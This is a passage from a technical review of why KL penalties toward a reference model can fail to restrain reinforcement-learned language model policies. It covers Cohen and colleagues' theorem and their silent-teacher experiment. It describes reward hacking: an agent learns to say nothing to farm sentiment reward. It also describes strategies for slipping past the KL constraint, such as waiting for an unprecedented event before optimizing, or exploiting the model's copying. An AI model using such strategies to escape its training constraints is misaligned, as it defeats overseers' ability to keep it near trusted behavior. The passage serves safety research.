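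In the experiments above, researchers wrote the repeated text and measured the model's probabilities. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) instead forced a word into a model's own speech and let it keep talking. They tested Moshi and PersonaPlex, two models that listen and speak at the same time. In 20 conversations where nobody had said "purple" in the previous two minutes, they made each model say it up to 32 times, then counted how often it came back over the next 20 seconds. Without the insertions, neither model said it. After 32 insertions, "purple" made up 28.4% of PersonaPlex's words, but its share of Moshi's words stayed below 10% at every number of insertions. All 20 conversations later became repetitive even without the insertions, so the effect may be smaller in conversations that don't.

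Forcing a word into the output resembles what a policy does with a trigger, and the gap between the two models shows how much the response depends on the reference model. The response can also depend on how a loop starts. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and had them always choose the most likely next token. The output fell into a loop in 82% of cases. The researchers then made a second set of prompts that showed each looping phrase twice. Both kinds of prompt led to exactly the same repeated text.

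When a loop grew out of ordinary text, the model gave the repeated tokens high probability from the beginning. When the prompt was only a phrase shown twice, the probability started much lower and rose sharply over the first few cycles. Different attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, contributed in the two cases. In the second case, some heads made leaving the loop more likely, and these heads grew in number and strength with each cycle, but the rest outweighed them. A policy that drifted into a loop by following the reference model's most likely tokens would therefore add little KL from the first repetition, while one that imposed a phrase would add more until the reference model gave the repeated tokens high probability.

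Repetition can also lead a language model to assign nonsense a higher probability per token than sensible text. Kim and colleagues computed the perplexity of their models' speech under three outside language models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower number means more predictable text. Under GPT-2, a stretch in which Moshi mostly repeated "a" had a perplexity of 4.5 (about 1.5 nats per token), while a friendly greeting had 68.9 (about 4.2 nats per token). They chose these examples to illustrate the effect, and across 2,750 one-minute stretches, the perplexity ranges for gibberish and readable speech overlapped.

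### Default predictions on unfamiliar inputs

A strange context may also give the reference model too little information to predict what comes next. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Some fine-tuning questions concern things the model has never learned. The model can't work out the answers, but it can reduce its average error by learning which answers are common among such questions. Kang and colleagues hypothesized that the model falls back on those common answers whenever a new question is also unfamiliar.

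To test it, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. Both models favored the correct answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C, whatever the question was. When they instead labeled unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar test questions. Attaching the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions didn't have this effect.

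Suppose a policy always answers B. On a familiar question where the reference model gives B a 1% chance, this adds 4.61 nats to the penalty. On an unfamiliar question where the reference model gives B its default 50% chance, it adds only 0.69. But the default doesn't change in response to the policy's answers, so the penalty recurs with every question and reaches 693 nats after a thousand unfamiliar ones. It stops accumulating only if the policy reproduces the default mix, or if the default is a single response, such as "I don't know", and the policy gives that response. Default predictions are therefore most useful to a policy that earns its reward with bland responses.

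The reward model can fail in the same contexts. When Kang and colleagues trained reward models on data in which every unfamiliar example had a correct answer, the models scored wrong answers to unfamiliar questions as correct. So a policy that moves the conversation to an obscure subject might both lower its KL penalty and raise its reward.

These experiments used ordinary questions about obscure facts. Kang and colleagues excluded inputs that look nothing like the fine-tuning data, on which they say models tend to produce nonsense. A conversation after a strange trigger may well be such an input, in which case expecting a bland default is an extrapolation. The default could also be repetition. Mahaut and Franzon cite earlier work in which models fell back on repeating themselves when unsure, smaller models more often than larger ones. In that case, unfamiliar input would start the repetition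 and copying would keep it going.

### A machine as the likely author

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues discuss how to get useful work safely from a model that only predicts text. One of their main worries is that the model may be predicting what another AI system would write, and that its users may not notice. They argue that this danger grows as people ask for more, because they then have to give the model a less likely condition to start from.

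The reference model's training data includes some machine-written text, as Ortega and colleagues had already noted of the web in 2021. If a strange opening is more common in machine text than in human text, it raises the probability that the author is a machine. For example, if machines wrote 1% of similar documents, and the opening is 50 times as common in those as in the rest, that probability rises to about 34%. From then on, about a third of the reference model's prediction would reflect what a machine would do next. The case for the KL penalty relies on what trusted people would never do, so it offers no assurance about that third.

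The 1% and the factor of 50 in this argument are invented, and none of the experiments above tested whether odd contexts make a reference model predict machine-like text. The argument also requires the odd opening to be more common in machine text than in human text. People write nonsense poems and paste the wrong thing into chat windows, and an opening that is equally rare among people and machines leaves the odds between them unchanged. Even if the model does predict machine text, most of the machine text in its training set may be spam or polite assistance, and predicting more of that wouldn't make dangerous behavior more likely.

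One could test the idea by comparing triggers that have the same low probability under the reference model, some typical of eccentric people and others of malfunctioning software. If the argument is right, the software-like triggers should lead to more continuations that no person would write.

### Expecting the behavior or failing to rule it out

A reference model can give a strange act a higher probability than it would in a normal conversation in two situations. It may put nearly all its probability on that one continuation, as with a blank turn after several blank turns. Or it may spread its probability so widely that almost any continuation gets a small share. The KL penalties in these two situations differ enormously.

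Suppose that after a trigger the reference model spreads its probability evenly over 100 kinds of reply, and the policy always gives the same kind. The first reply adds 4.61 nats to the KL divergence. If the reference model's probabilities never change, every later reply adds the same amount, for a total of 4,605 nats over 1,000 turns. If the first few replies instead make the reference model assign that kind a probability close to 1, later replies add almost nothing. A strange behavior can therefore often start when the reference model gives it only some probability, but the total stays small over a long run only if that probability becomes high. Copying and evidence about the writer can both raise it. A fixed default can't, because it doesn't depend on what the policy has done.

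The speech models are an extreme case of spread-out predictions. Kim and colleagues played the same 90 seconds of audio to a model once after a fresh start and once after a long conversation. They measured the entropy of its predictions for the next text token, which is the average penalty, in nats, for a token drawn from those predictions. The entropy was 0.28 after the fresh start and 7.76 after the long conversation, by which time the models were producing gibberish. Their other experiments linked the gibberish to a technical fault, the loss of the first entry in the model's stored context, rather than to anything strange in the conversation.

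If a reference model were in that state, a policy that copied its predictions would add no KL. A policy that had to produce one particular passage, typical of that gibberish, would add an average of 7.76 nats per token and would use up a 10-nat budget by the second token. A policy could therefore earn a reward for any sort of gibberish with very little added KL, but it would need much more to earn a reward for a precise message.

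### What would bring normal predictions back

When a reference model generates text by itself, it often returns to normal after behaving strangely. If it gives a 99% chance to another strange turn and a 1% chance to a normal one, it will return to normal after about 100 turns on average. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is partly why sampling tokens at random produces fewer loops than always taking the most likely token. Under a KL penalty, though, the tokens come from the policy, which can make every turn strange while adding only 0.01 nats per turn to the KL divergence.

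The user's replies can also change what the reference model predicts, and the policy doesn't control them. If the user asks what is wrong, the reference model may predict an apology and an ordinary answer, so further strangeness adds KL again. But if the user also goes silent or plays along, the reference model becomes more likely to predict further strangeness. Normal turns from the policy would also be evidence for a return to normal behavior, but if the switch to strange behavior increases reward, training doesn't encourage the policy to write them.

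Removing the old text also helps, at least when a single event triggered the behavior. Suppose the policy opens by announcing that everything to follow is a play about a rude butler. Once that announcement is too far back for the reference model to read, only the later rudeness gives it reason to predict more. If the behavior is repetitive, however, each repetition adds new evidence that it will continue, and the original trigger no longer matters. Clearing all the text removes both the trigger and the repetitions. Dropping only the oldest text has its own risk, since in Moshi and PersonaPlex the gibberish appeared only after the first stored entry was gone.

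For copying, the reference model's training can change the prediction. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, with an objective that makes each repetition less likely than the one before by a fixed factor. If that factor were one half, each repetition of a token would add 0.69 nats more to the penalty than the last. This training only affects repeated sentences, so it would not raise the running penalty of a policy that had switched to writing like a rude but inventive author and never repeated itself.

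## The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can become weak as soon as something happens for the first time, even if the reference model is an ideal imitator. The predictions of such an imitator take into account every pattern a computer could express, each weighted correctly by the evidence for it. So although more data or a larger network might stop a reference model from copying any repeated phrase or falling back on a default answer, the penalty could still become weak after an unprecedented event.

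### Solomonoff induction and description length

The ideal imitator is a Bayesian mixture that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, now known as Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that take the history so far and a supply of random bits, and output the next symbol. Each program therefore assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. Before any data arrive, a program of *n* bits has weight 2^(−*n*), so a 10-bit program starts with weight 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the mixture updates its weights in the same way as the earlier mixture with two possible writers of "ok".

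The *description length* of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A string of a million zeros has a small K, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million. The first million digits of pi also have a small K, because a short program computes them, even though they look as patternless as the coin flips. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to the other.

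Behavior also has a description length, which can be small even when the behavior is intricate. A short program can play perfect chess by listing every possible continuation of the game and picking the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer could finish running it, but Solomonoff induction weights programs only by length, so running time doesn't matter.

An agent's history alternates between its actions and its observations. Cohen and colleagues use the mixture to predict both, with separate weights for each. The action predictions, learned from the demonstrator, serve as the reference model, and the observation predictions serve as the agent's model of the world.

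### What counts as an unprecedented event

In this theorem, an event is any condition on the history that a program can check, such as "the word 'zeppelin' has appeared" or "the user has written three messages in Latin". An event is *unprecedented* when the history first satisfies the condition. The history begins with the demonstrations, so if a user wrote three messages in Latin in one of them, that event can't be unprecedented later. The description length of an event, K(E), is the length of the shortest program that checks for it.

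The idea comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a closely related measure called stopping complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that scans the history from the beginning and halts at a particular moment. Moments with lower stopping complexity are more novel.

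An unprecedented event can be ordinary. The first message after midnight on January 1, 2030 will be unprecedented even if it asks for a pancake recipe, because no earlier message will have been sent after that time. The theorem depends on the event being new and on a short program being able to recognize it.

### The statement

Let U be a utility function, which gives every complete interaction a score, and let a policy's *value* be its expected score according to the agent's world model. Suppose an event E happens for the first time at time *t*. Choose any value *v* below the best achievable one, as close to it as you like. Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy has a value above *v* and a limited KL from the imitator:

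KL from time *t* to the end < [K(U) + K(E) + K(*u*) + *d*] × ln 2 nats

Here *u* is a rescaled version of the target *v*, and *d* is a constant that doesn't depend on the utility function or the event. The bracket is in bits, and multiplying by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to nats.

The bound includes neither the number of demonstrations nor the probability that the demonstrator would behave this way, which may be zero. The episode's length matters only because a program for U may have to specify it, which takes few bits even for a length like ten million steps.

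### The proof

The proof needs a program that optimizes U. This program tries candidate policies with more and more computation and keeps a lower estimate of what it could achieve, which can only rise. Once the estimate exceeds a target, the program stops searching and follows the policy it has found. Without a target, it would search forever, because it can't determine whether a policy is the best possible. It also can't compute values exactly, but it can approach from below the product of the value and the probability that the world model gave to the past, so Cohen and colleagues set the target *u* for that product.

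Now take any program *s* in the imitator's mixture and build a twin. The twin checks whether E has happened. If it hasn't, the twin runs *s*. If it has, the twin runs the optimizer. To write the twin, one needs *s* itself, a test for E, the utility function, the target, and some fixed code to connect the parts and carry out the search. Its extra length is therefore at most

B = K(E) + K(U) + K(*u*) + *d* bits

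and its starting weight is at least 2^(−B) times that of *s*.

Before E, a program and its twin give the same probability to every symbol. Whatever the demonstrations do to the weight of one, they do to the weight of the other, and the ratio between the two stays where it started. Suppose there are three hypotheses about the demonstrator, A, B and C, with starting weights in the ratio 50:30:20, and that each has a twin 10 bits longer. Suppose also that A gave the demonstrations a probability of 0.001, B 0.1 and C 0.01:

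| Hypothesis | Weight before the data | Twin's weight before | Weight after the data | Twin's weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.95% | 0.049% | 1.54% | 0.0015% |
| B | 29.97% | 0.029% | 92.22% | 0.0901% |
| C | 19.98% | 0.020% | 6.15% | 0.0060% |
| All three | 99.9% | 0.098% | 99.9% | 0.098% |

The data have nearly settled which hypothesis is right, but the twins together still hold one part in 1,025 of the weight. In the full mixture every program has a twin, so the twins together hold at least 2^(−B) of the weight when E happens. Cohen and colleagues add up the weight of all the twins, so their bound doesn't depend on how much weight the true hypothesis has gained, as it would if they used only the twin of the true demonstrator.

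After E, all the twins behave identically, because they all run the same optimizer. The imitator's probability for any sequence of later actions is then at least 2^(−B) times the optimizer's. This is the usual bound for a hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture, and it gives

ln(optimizer's probability / imitator's probability) < B × ln 2

for every sequence of actions and every sequence of observations. A policy that runs the optimizer therefore stays within the bound whatever the rest of the world does. In the example with 10 bits, the limit is 6.93 nats.

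The 2024 preprint divides B by log 2, where this derivation multiplies. With natural logarithms, this makes the preprint's limit about 2.08 times as large. If B is 50 bits, the preprint's limit is 72.1 nats instead of 34.7. The theorem is true in either form, since a policy that satisfies the smaller limit also satisfies the larger.

The twins affect the imitator's predictions because the imitator averages over hypotheses. The proof fails for a pessimistic imitator, like the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which instead uses the lowest probability among the plausible hypotheses. The proof also relies on the mistake that Ortega and colleagues identified, since each action the optimizer takes after E counts as evidence for the twins. If those actions didn't count as evidence, the penalty could recur at every step.

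The danger in the theorem comes from adding an optimizer to the imitator, not from the imitator acting alone. If the twins had only their guaranteed share and B were 50 bits, someone drawing actions from the imitator would see the optimizer take over about once in 10^15 such events. Adding an optimizer can make that behavior certain with a KL divergence of 35 nats. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity by itself, including one they call the Simplicity of Optimality Argument.

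### Causing the event or waiting for it

The bound starts when E happens, so it covers the selection cost and the running cost. The trigger cost comes before E, so the theorem doesn't limit it.

A policy that causes E by its own actions must add the trigger cost. If the imitator would bring E about with probability *p*, the total is at most

ln(1/*p*) + B × ln 2 nats

With *p* at one in a thousand and B at 50 bits, that is 6.9 + 34.7, or 41.6 nats.

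A policy can avoid the first term by waiting. It copies the imitator exactly until E happens by itself, which adds nothing to the KL, and then starts to optimize. The appendix to Cohen and colleagues' paper describes this strategy. As in the earlier example of a switch at turn 901, the policy still has its whole KL budget when E happens. The user might cause E, for example by writing three messages in Latin, and the user's words add no KL.

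While the policy waits for the event, it earns only as much reward as the imitator would, so Cohen and colleagues limit the argument to goals that don't require urgent action. A useful event may never occur in a chatbot conversation that ends after ten turns, but an agent that works for a year can wait a week for one and still have most of the year left.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists. If the KL budget is larger than the total KL divergence from waiting and then optimizing, the best policy within the budget must have at least as high a value as this one, though it may achieve that value in a different way. The budget then no longer guarantees that the policy will act like the demonstrator, even if the imitator learned from an enormous number of demonstrations.

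### How slowly simple events run out

More demonstrations remove some events. Suppose a user writes three messages in Latin and the demonstrator replies as usual. The twins that would have started optimizing at that point predicted a different reply, and if they were certain of it, their weight falls to zero. An optimizer would then need a different event. With enough data, the remaining events might be expected to become so complicated that B exceeds any reasonable budget.

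That does happen, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 2 concerns the simplest unprecedented event still to come after time *t*. As *t* increases, the description length of that event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including log *t* and log log *t*.

The proof uses only clock events of the form "*T* steps have passed." Each is unprecedented exactly once, at step *T*, and its description is as long as that of the number *T*, up to a constant. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, such as 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10. To use up all the clock events with descriptions of up to *n* bits, the history would have to be longer than the largest number that any program of that length can print before halting. That number grows faster with *n* than any computable function, so as the history gets longer, the description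 length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function.

The proposition doesn't guarantee that the next very simple event will occur within an episode. It may be so far away, say at step 10^(10^10), that an agent waiting for it will never get to act. Very simple events are also scarce. Fewer than 1,024 programs are shorter than 10 bits, and each can mark at most one moment as the first occurrence of its event, so no history, however long, can contain more than 1,023 such moments.

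For a policy that can't wait, it helps to ask how much it would take to use the present moment, whatever that is. Every step number is a possible event, and Ebtekar and Cohen use a standard code that writes the number *n* in about log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log₂ *n* bits. Leaving out the constant:

| Steps so far | Bits to specify an arbitrary step | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.6 | 11.5 |
| 1 million | 28.6 | 19.8 |
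| 1 trillion | 50.5 | 35.0 |

A policy can therefore start optimizing at any time, and the event term in its KL bound grows only with the logarithm of the history's length. Doubling the data from 1 million steps to 2 million raises that term by about 0.8 nats. The same logarithm appeared in the earlier example of the writer who switches to "ok" at an unknown turn. A simpler event at the right moment, such as the first message in Latin, would make the event term smaller still.

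The mixture can also be slow to learn that something will never happen. Ebtekar and Cohen explain that when an agent has only ever received non-negative rewards, its confidence that all future rewards will be non-negative may rise more slowly than any computable function. Its confidence about the near future usually rises much sooner. Similarly, an imitator can become fairly sure that the demonstrator won't do something in the next hour while still allowing that the demonstrator might do it someday, and a patient optimizer can wait for a suitable moment.

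### How large the bound is

The theorem gives no value for the constant *d*, which includes the code for the optimizer's search. The budgets of 10 and 20 nats in Cohen and colleagues' experiments equal 14.4 and 28.9 bits. Ordinary program text uses 8 bits per character, so 20 nats is enough for fewer than four characters. Nobody could write a general planner that short in an ordinary programming language. A looser budget of 0.1 nats per token over 10,000 tokens totals 1,000 nats, or about 180 characters.

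The bound therefore can't be used to predict what a particular language model will do under a particular budget. It does establish that, beyond some fixed number of bits, more data and longer episodes give the designer very little more protection. The actual KL may also be far below the bound, because the bound counts only the weight of these specially constructed twins and leaves out any other hypothesis that predicts similar behavior.

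The utility term can be huge. If U is a reward model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, writing it out in full takes 112 billion bits, and the bound becomes about 78 billion nats. But a policy doesn't need the full reward model if a simpler rule would score nearly as well, and the same twin construction works for that rule. The silent teacher, for example, needed only the rule "say nothing" to earn half marks on every reply. If the rewards appear among the agent's observations, the utility function could be as simple as "add up the rewards". The optimizer would then learn from the history how to obtain them, using a world model that is itself a short program, so the complexity of the world doesn't add to the bound.

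The target *u* includes the probability of the whole past, so specifying it to full precision could take a great many bits, but a rounded target works nearly as well. After a history to which the world model gave a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000), *u* is a binary fraction with about a million zeros after the point. To get within 1% of the best value, the program needs the position of the leading 1, which takes about 29 bits, and about 7 digits after it. The total is 36 bits, or 25 nats, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of zeros.

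### Value according to the agent's own model

"Near-optimal" in the theorem means near-optimal by the agent's own predictions, which are least reliable just after an unprecedented event. The twin construction applies to the world as well as to the demonstrator. For every hypothesis about how the world works, there is another that matches it until E and differs afterward. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the future under a mixture of such hypotheses as ambiguous at novel moments. The agent might therefore predict a high score for a policy that actually scores poorly.

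The agent's mistakes wouldn't necessarily make it safer. A policy that takes drastic action for a reward that never arrives has still taken the action, and the theorem's limit on its KL still applies. A more cautious agent might avoid novelty altogether if it considered large losses possible, which is how Ebtekar and Cohen propose to make agents safer. Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't assume such caution. It allows any computable utility function, including ones that the agent can maximize only by staying in familiar situations.

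### Could a real network predict the optimizer?

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, because calculating the exact probabilities requires knowing which programs will eventually produce an output, and no program can determine that in every case. Approximations get closer to the exact probabilities with more computation, and the appendix formally defines its agent in terms of them, but they are still far beyond any practical computer.

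Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They reply that Solomonoff induction formalizes "unbelievably careful and open-minded probabilistic reasoning", so a failure there should make people wary as machine-learning systems become more careful and open-minded. Ebtekar and Cohen add that AIXI, an ideal agent built on the same kind of mixture, can serve as a model of advanced AI because large neural networks also favor simple patterns.

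The analogy is weakest on computation. Every twin contains a planner, and Solomonoff induction gives the planner a substantial weight because its code is short, even if the planner would need longer than the age of the universe to choose one action. A neural network does a limited amount of computation for each token. It might detect that a planner has taken over but be unable to predict what the planner will do.

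Suppose one side in a chess game starts to play like a machine far stronger than the reference model. The reference model may identify the player with certainty and still assign equal probability to five moves at each turn. A policy that always finds the best move then adds ln 5, or 1.61 nats, of KL divergence per move, which comes to about 64 nats over 40 moves. The theorem bounds this total for the ideal imitator, but the real reference model can't calculate the best move, so the divergence keeps growing.

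This objection has limits. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so it uses no more computation per token than the reference model has available, and a network of that size could in principle predict the policy's tokens. Whether the reference model does predict them depends on what it learned. It would have to model both the demonstrators and the optimizer with the same parameters, and training rewards it only for predicting the demonstrators.

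The small networks that Xie and colleagues trained are evidence against such open-mindedness, since they couldn't pick up patterns absent from their training text. But human text is full of sudden changes, as when people start role-playing or quoting someone else, or a program's output turns into error messages. A network that predicts such text well needs something like the twins' structure, "as before until E, then differently". The networks of Genewein and colleagues learned to handle abrupt changes, but their training data contained such changes, and what followed each change was itself a pattern they had learned to predict.

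For today's reference models, a plausible middle case is a twin whose second half is familiar or easy to compute. An elaborate plan would keep adding KL at each surprising step. A policy that repeats one simple action avoids this, because once the reference model has detected the repetition, it needs almost no computation to predict the next action.

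## The experiment with a teacher that learned to say nothing

The silent teacher is a policy of this kind. Cohen and colleagues trained it to see whether reinforcement learning would get around a KL limit in a real language model, outside the idealized setting of their theorem. They used the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The base version only predicts text and has not been trained as an assistant. They wrote in 2024 that the systems of the time were too weak to show precisely the failure their theorem describes. Models have improved greatly since then, so this is now a historical result.

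### The lesson and its reward

The lesson is a transcript with turns for a teacher and a student. After the label "Teacher:", the agent adds tokens until it writes "Student:". Mixtral then writes the student's reply and ends it with "Teacher:". DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, then scores the reply from 0 to 1, and this score is the agent's reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens, including labels and student replies.

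The agent's total reward is the sum of these scores, so it gains by fitting more replies into the transcript. Suppose 250 tokens are left, and a friendly exchange takes 50 tokens and scores the full 1 point. Five such exchanges earn 5 points. A silent exchange contains only labels and line breaks, and scores half a point. If it takes 10 tokens, 25 of them fit, earning 12.5 points. These token counts are invented, but Cohen and colleagues also think silence is probably the best strategy for this reward. If the reward had been the average score per reply, a cheerful student would have earned the agent more than a silent one.

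Mixtral was both the student and the reference model. The student's temperature, which sets how random its choices are, was 0.05. This raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the 20th power, so a token that was twice as likely as its nearest rival becomes about a million times as likely. Once an empty reply was the student's most likely response, even by a modest margin, the student would almost always give it. The experiment therefore made mutual silence easier to maintain than it would be with most people, who might ask about the silence.

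### Building the budget into the policy

An invented example shows why a fixed penalty per token can be hard to tune, as Cohen and colleagues found. Suppose silence earns 10 points more than ordinary talk and adds 20 nats of KL divergence. The penalty outweighs that gain only if the coefficient β is above 0.5. But early in training the agent finds only small improvements, perhaps a tenth of a point for one nat, and with β that high, each of them would lower the objective. For the agent to start learning, β has to be below 0.1, and then the penalty for silence is less than 2 points when the agent later discovers it.

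Later papers disagree about how general this difficulty is. *ARMOR* (2026) describes training a math model with a KL penalty toward the model's best earlier version, and concludes that the penalty wasn't enough to make training both stable and productive. But in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable. The amount of KL that worked well depended on model size, so there is nothing special about 10 or 20 nats.

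One alternative is the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to adjust β. According to the formula in Lambert's RLHF Book slides, it changes β by at most 2% per update, so it doesn't stop the policy from exceeding the target in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues instead built the limit into the policy itself, which chooses each token in four steps:

1. A trained network adjusts Mixtral's scores for all 32,000 possible tokens, which produces a new set of probabilities.
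2. An extra output of the network decides what fraction of the remaining KL budget to use on this token.
3. The software searches for the blend of the new probabilities and Mixtral's own that has exactly this KL. If even the new probabilities alone have a smaller KL, it uses those.
4. After drawing a token from the blend, the software subtracts that token's log-ratio from the budget.

At the start of training, the fraction in the second step is one sixteenth. With 20 nats left, this allows 1.25 nats for the next token. Suppose Mixtral gives a 1% probability to a line break in place of the teacher's first word, and the network's adjusted probabilities make the line break certain. The blend then gives the line break a probability of about 42%. If the agent draws it, the log-ratio is about 3.7 nats, and 16.3 remain. If the agent draws another token, the log-ratio is about −0.5, and the budget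 grows to 20.5.

Mixtral stays frozen, and the trained part of the policy is a single layer with about 393 million weights. Its inputs are the activations of Mixtral's last three hidden layers and the fraction of the episode that remains, so the agent can behave differently near the start and near the end.

Cohen and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 6 million steps. The budget started at zero, where an agent can only copy Mixtral, and rose steadily to its final value over the first 3 million steps. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four as insufficiently optimized because it earned much less reward than the others.

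### Two agents, two degrees of silence

Besides switching to silence early on, the 20-nat agent also stopped putting blank lines between turns. Fewer line breaks left room for more replies and so for more reward. This change, too, incurred basically all of its KL penalty at once, presumably because Mixtral copies the layout of the text so far. In the invented example, dropping two line breaks per exchange would cut a silent exchange from 10 tokens to 8, so 31 exchanges would fit in 250 tokens instead of 25.

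The change of spacing required more KL divergence than the 10-nat agent was allowed, and the agent couldn't guarantee empty replies either. It still used almost all of its 10 nats trying to establish silence, and sometimes succeeded. Cohen and colleagues printed the first transcripts they looked at, though they say they might have chosen others if these had been especially unusual.

They also plotted how much of the budget went to each successive empty response, and most of it went to the first few. The policy's design partly explains this. An agent that used one sixteenth of its remaining budget with each token would, on average, use half of the total within its first 11 tokens, whatever it was trying to do. Heavy early use is therefore weak evidence that the agent had learned to use its budget early.

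The later silence is stronger evidence because, when the budget is nearly gone, the third step forces the blend to be almost identical to Mixtral's own predictions. If Mixtral had still assigned silence a low probability, the 20-nat agent would have had to go back to talking. It stayed silent, so Mixtral must have come to assign silence a high probability.

### Twice the length on the same budget

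Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents for another 3 million steps on episodes of 512 tokens with the same budgets, which halved the KL available per token. One might expect a policy held closer to the reference model at each token to act more like it and behave oddly less often, even if a longer chat contained more odd behavior in total.

Steady drift would have a weaker effect on each token in a longer transcript. Spread evenly over 256 tokens, a budget of 10 nats could raise the probability of some choice from 10% to about 19%, as in the earlier example. Over 512 tokens, the same budget could raise it only to about 16%. A context switch, however, affects a larger share of a longer transcript. If it takes 60 tokens to establish silence, and the silence then lasts to the end, it covers 77% of a 256-token transcript and 88% of a 512-token one.

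With the 20-nat budget, empty responses made up a larger share of the teacher's turns in the longer episodes, as expected from a context switch. With 10 nats, the share stayed about the same. The smaller budget may have left too little to restart the silence each time the teacher broke it, and these restarts would use more nats in a longer episode, but Cohen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

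Agents with the same average KL per token also behaved differently. Ten nats over 256 tokens and 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token. The 10-nat agent was silent only some of the time, while the 20-nat agent in the longer episodes was silent even more often than the 20-nat agent in the shorter ones. The average KL per token is therefore a poor measure of how far an agent's behavior has moved from the reference model's.

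### How GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts

To compare the teachers, Cohen and colleagues showed pairs of transcripts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and asked which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first teacher in each pair, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Pair | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
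| 20-nat agent against reference model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent against reference model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

GPT-3.5 rated the teaching as worse and simpler as the KL budget increased. The 10-nat agent lost to the reference model on quality almost as often as the 20-nat agent did, even though it was only partly silent. Its transcripts were more varied than the 20-nat agent's, and it won 29% of the comparisons on complexity.

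The widths of the intervals correspond to about 300 comparisons for each percentage. The intervals account for sampling error in those comparisons, but not for variation between training runs or mistakes by the judge. GPT-3.5 is a weak model by present standards, and a judge that preferred fuller transcripts would have produced a similar pattern. But even a weak judge can identify a blank transcript as simpler than a conversation. The quality comparison is more open to doubt, though a teacher that ignores the student would presumably lose with human judges too.

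### Which steps of the theorem the agents followed

Cohen and colleagues break their theoretical argument into four claims. First, an imitator gives some probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take, because it has too little information to exclude them. Second, an optimizer can use that probability to build a policy. Third, policies with near-maximum reward have short descriptions. Fourth, an imitator is especially unlikely to exclude simple behavior, above all in new situations.

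The experiment supports the second claim best, because the agent turned an initially unlikely silence into the expected continuation. The first claim also depends on how human teachers behave, and Cohen and colleagues rely on a guess that fewer than one in 22,000 would act this way.

The experiment did not test the third claim, as they acknowledge. The teacher's rule was simple because it was to write nothing, not because a short program could search for the best strategy. Silence was probably also the best strategy, but that was due to this particular reward. The experiment doesn't show how much KL the teacher would have needed if the best strategy had been subtle flattery adapted to each student.

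The evidence for the fourth claim is indirect. The agents settled on a simple behavior, but it also had the highest reward, so its simplicity may not be why they settled on it. Another possible reason is that the policy had only one trained layer, which can easily learn to raise the score of a line break but may have been unable to learn a long and varied strategy, however little KL that strategy needed. A better test would compare a repetitive behavior with an elaborate one that has the same reward and the same initial probability under the reference model, and measure the KL needed to sustain each.

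The experiment also had few runs. After the one exclusion, three agents remained at each budget, all trained on the same task with the same reference model. Discarding a poorly trained agent makes sense if the question is what a competent optimizer does under a KL limit, but one of the four training runs at the smaller budget didn't produce a comparably rewarding policy. The number of runs was probably small partly because all seven took about 25 days on two A100 GPUs.

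The experiment also used a hard budget instead of the more usual penalty with a coefficient β. An agent with a budget has no reason to leave any of it unused, because unused nats don't add to its reward. The experiment therefore shows what can fit within 10 or 20 nats, but not which values of β would have prevented the silence.

### Related measurements in newer models

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment. Ebtekar and Cohen continue the theoretical work with a method that deals with an agent's beliefs about rewards, but they don't repeat the experiment. Some other papers measure parts of the same pattern in language models trained for ordinary purposes.

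*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compares a reference model with the same model after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The KL was high for the early tokens of a response and substantially lower for later ones. The paper's explanation is that most of what distinguishes a preferred answer comes near its start, and that the later tokens follow from the earlier ones. The model was answering ordinary instructions, so KL concentrated at the beginning is not a warning sign by itself. A model that has learned to open with a helpful plan could have much the same KL pattern as a teacher that has learned to say nothing.

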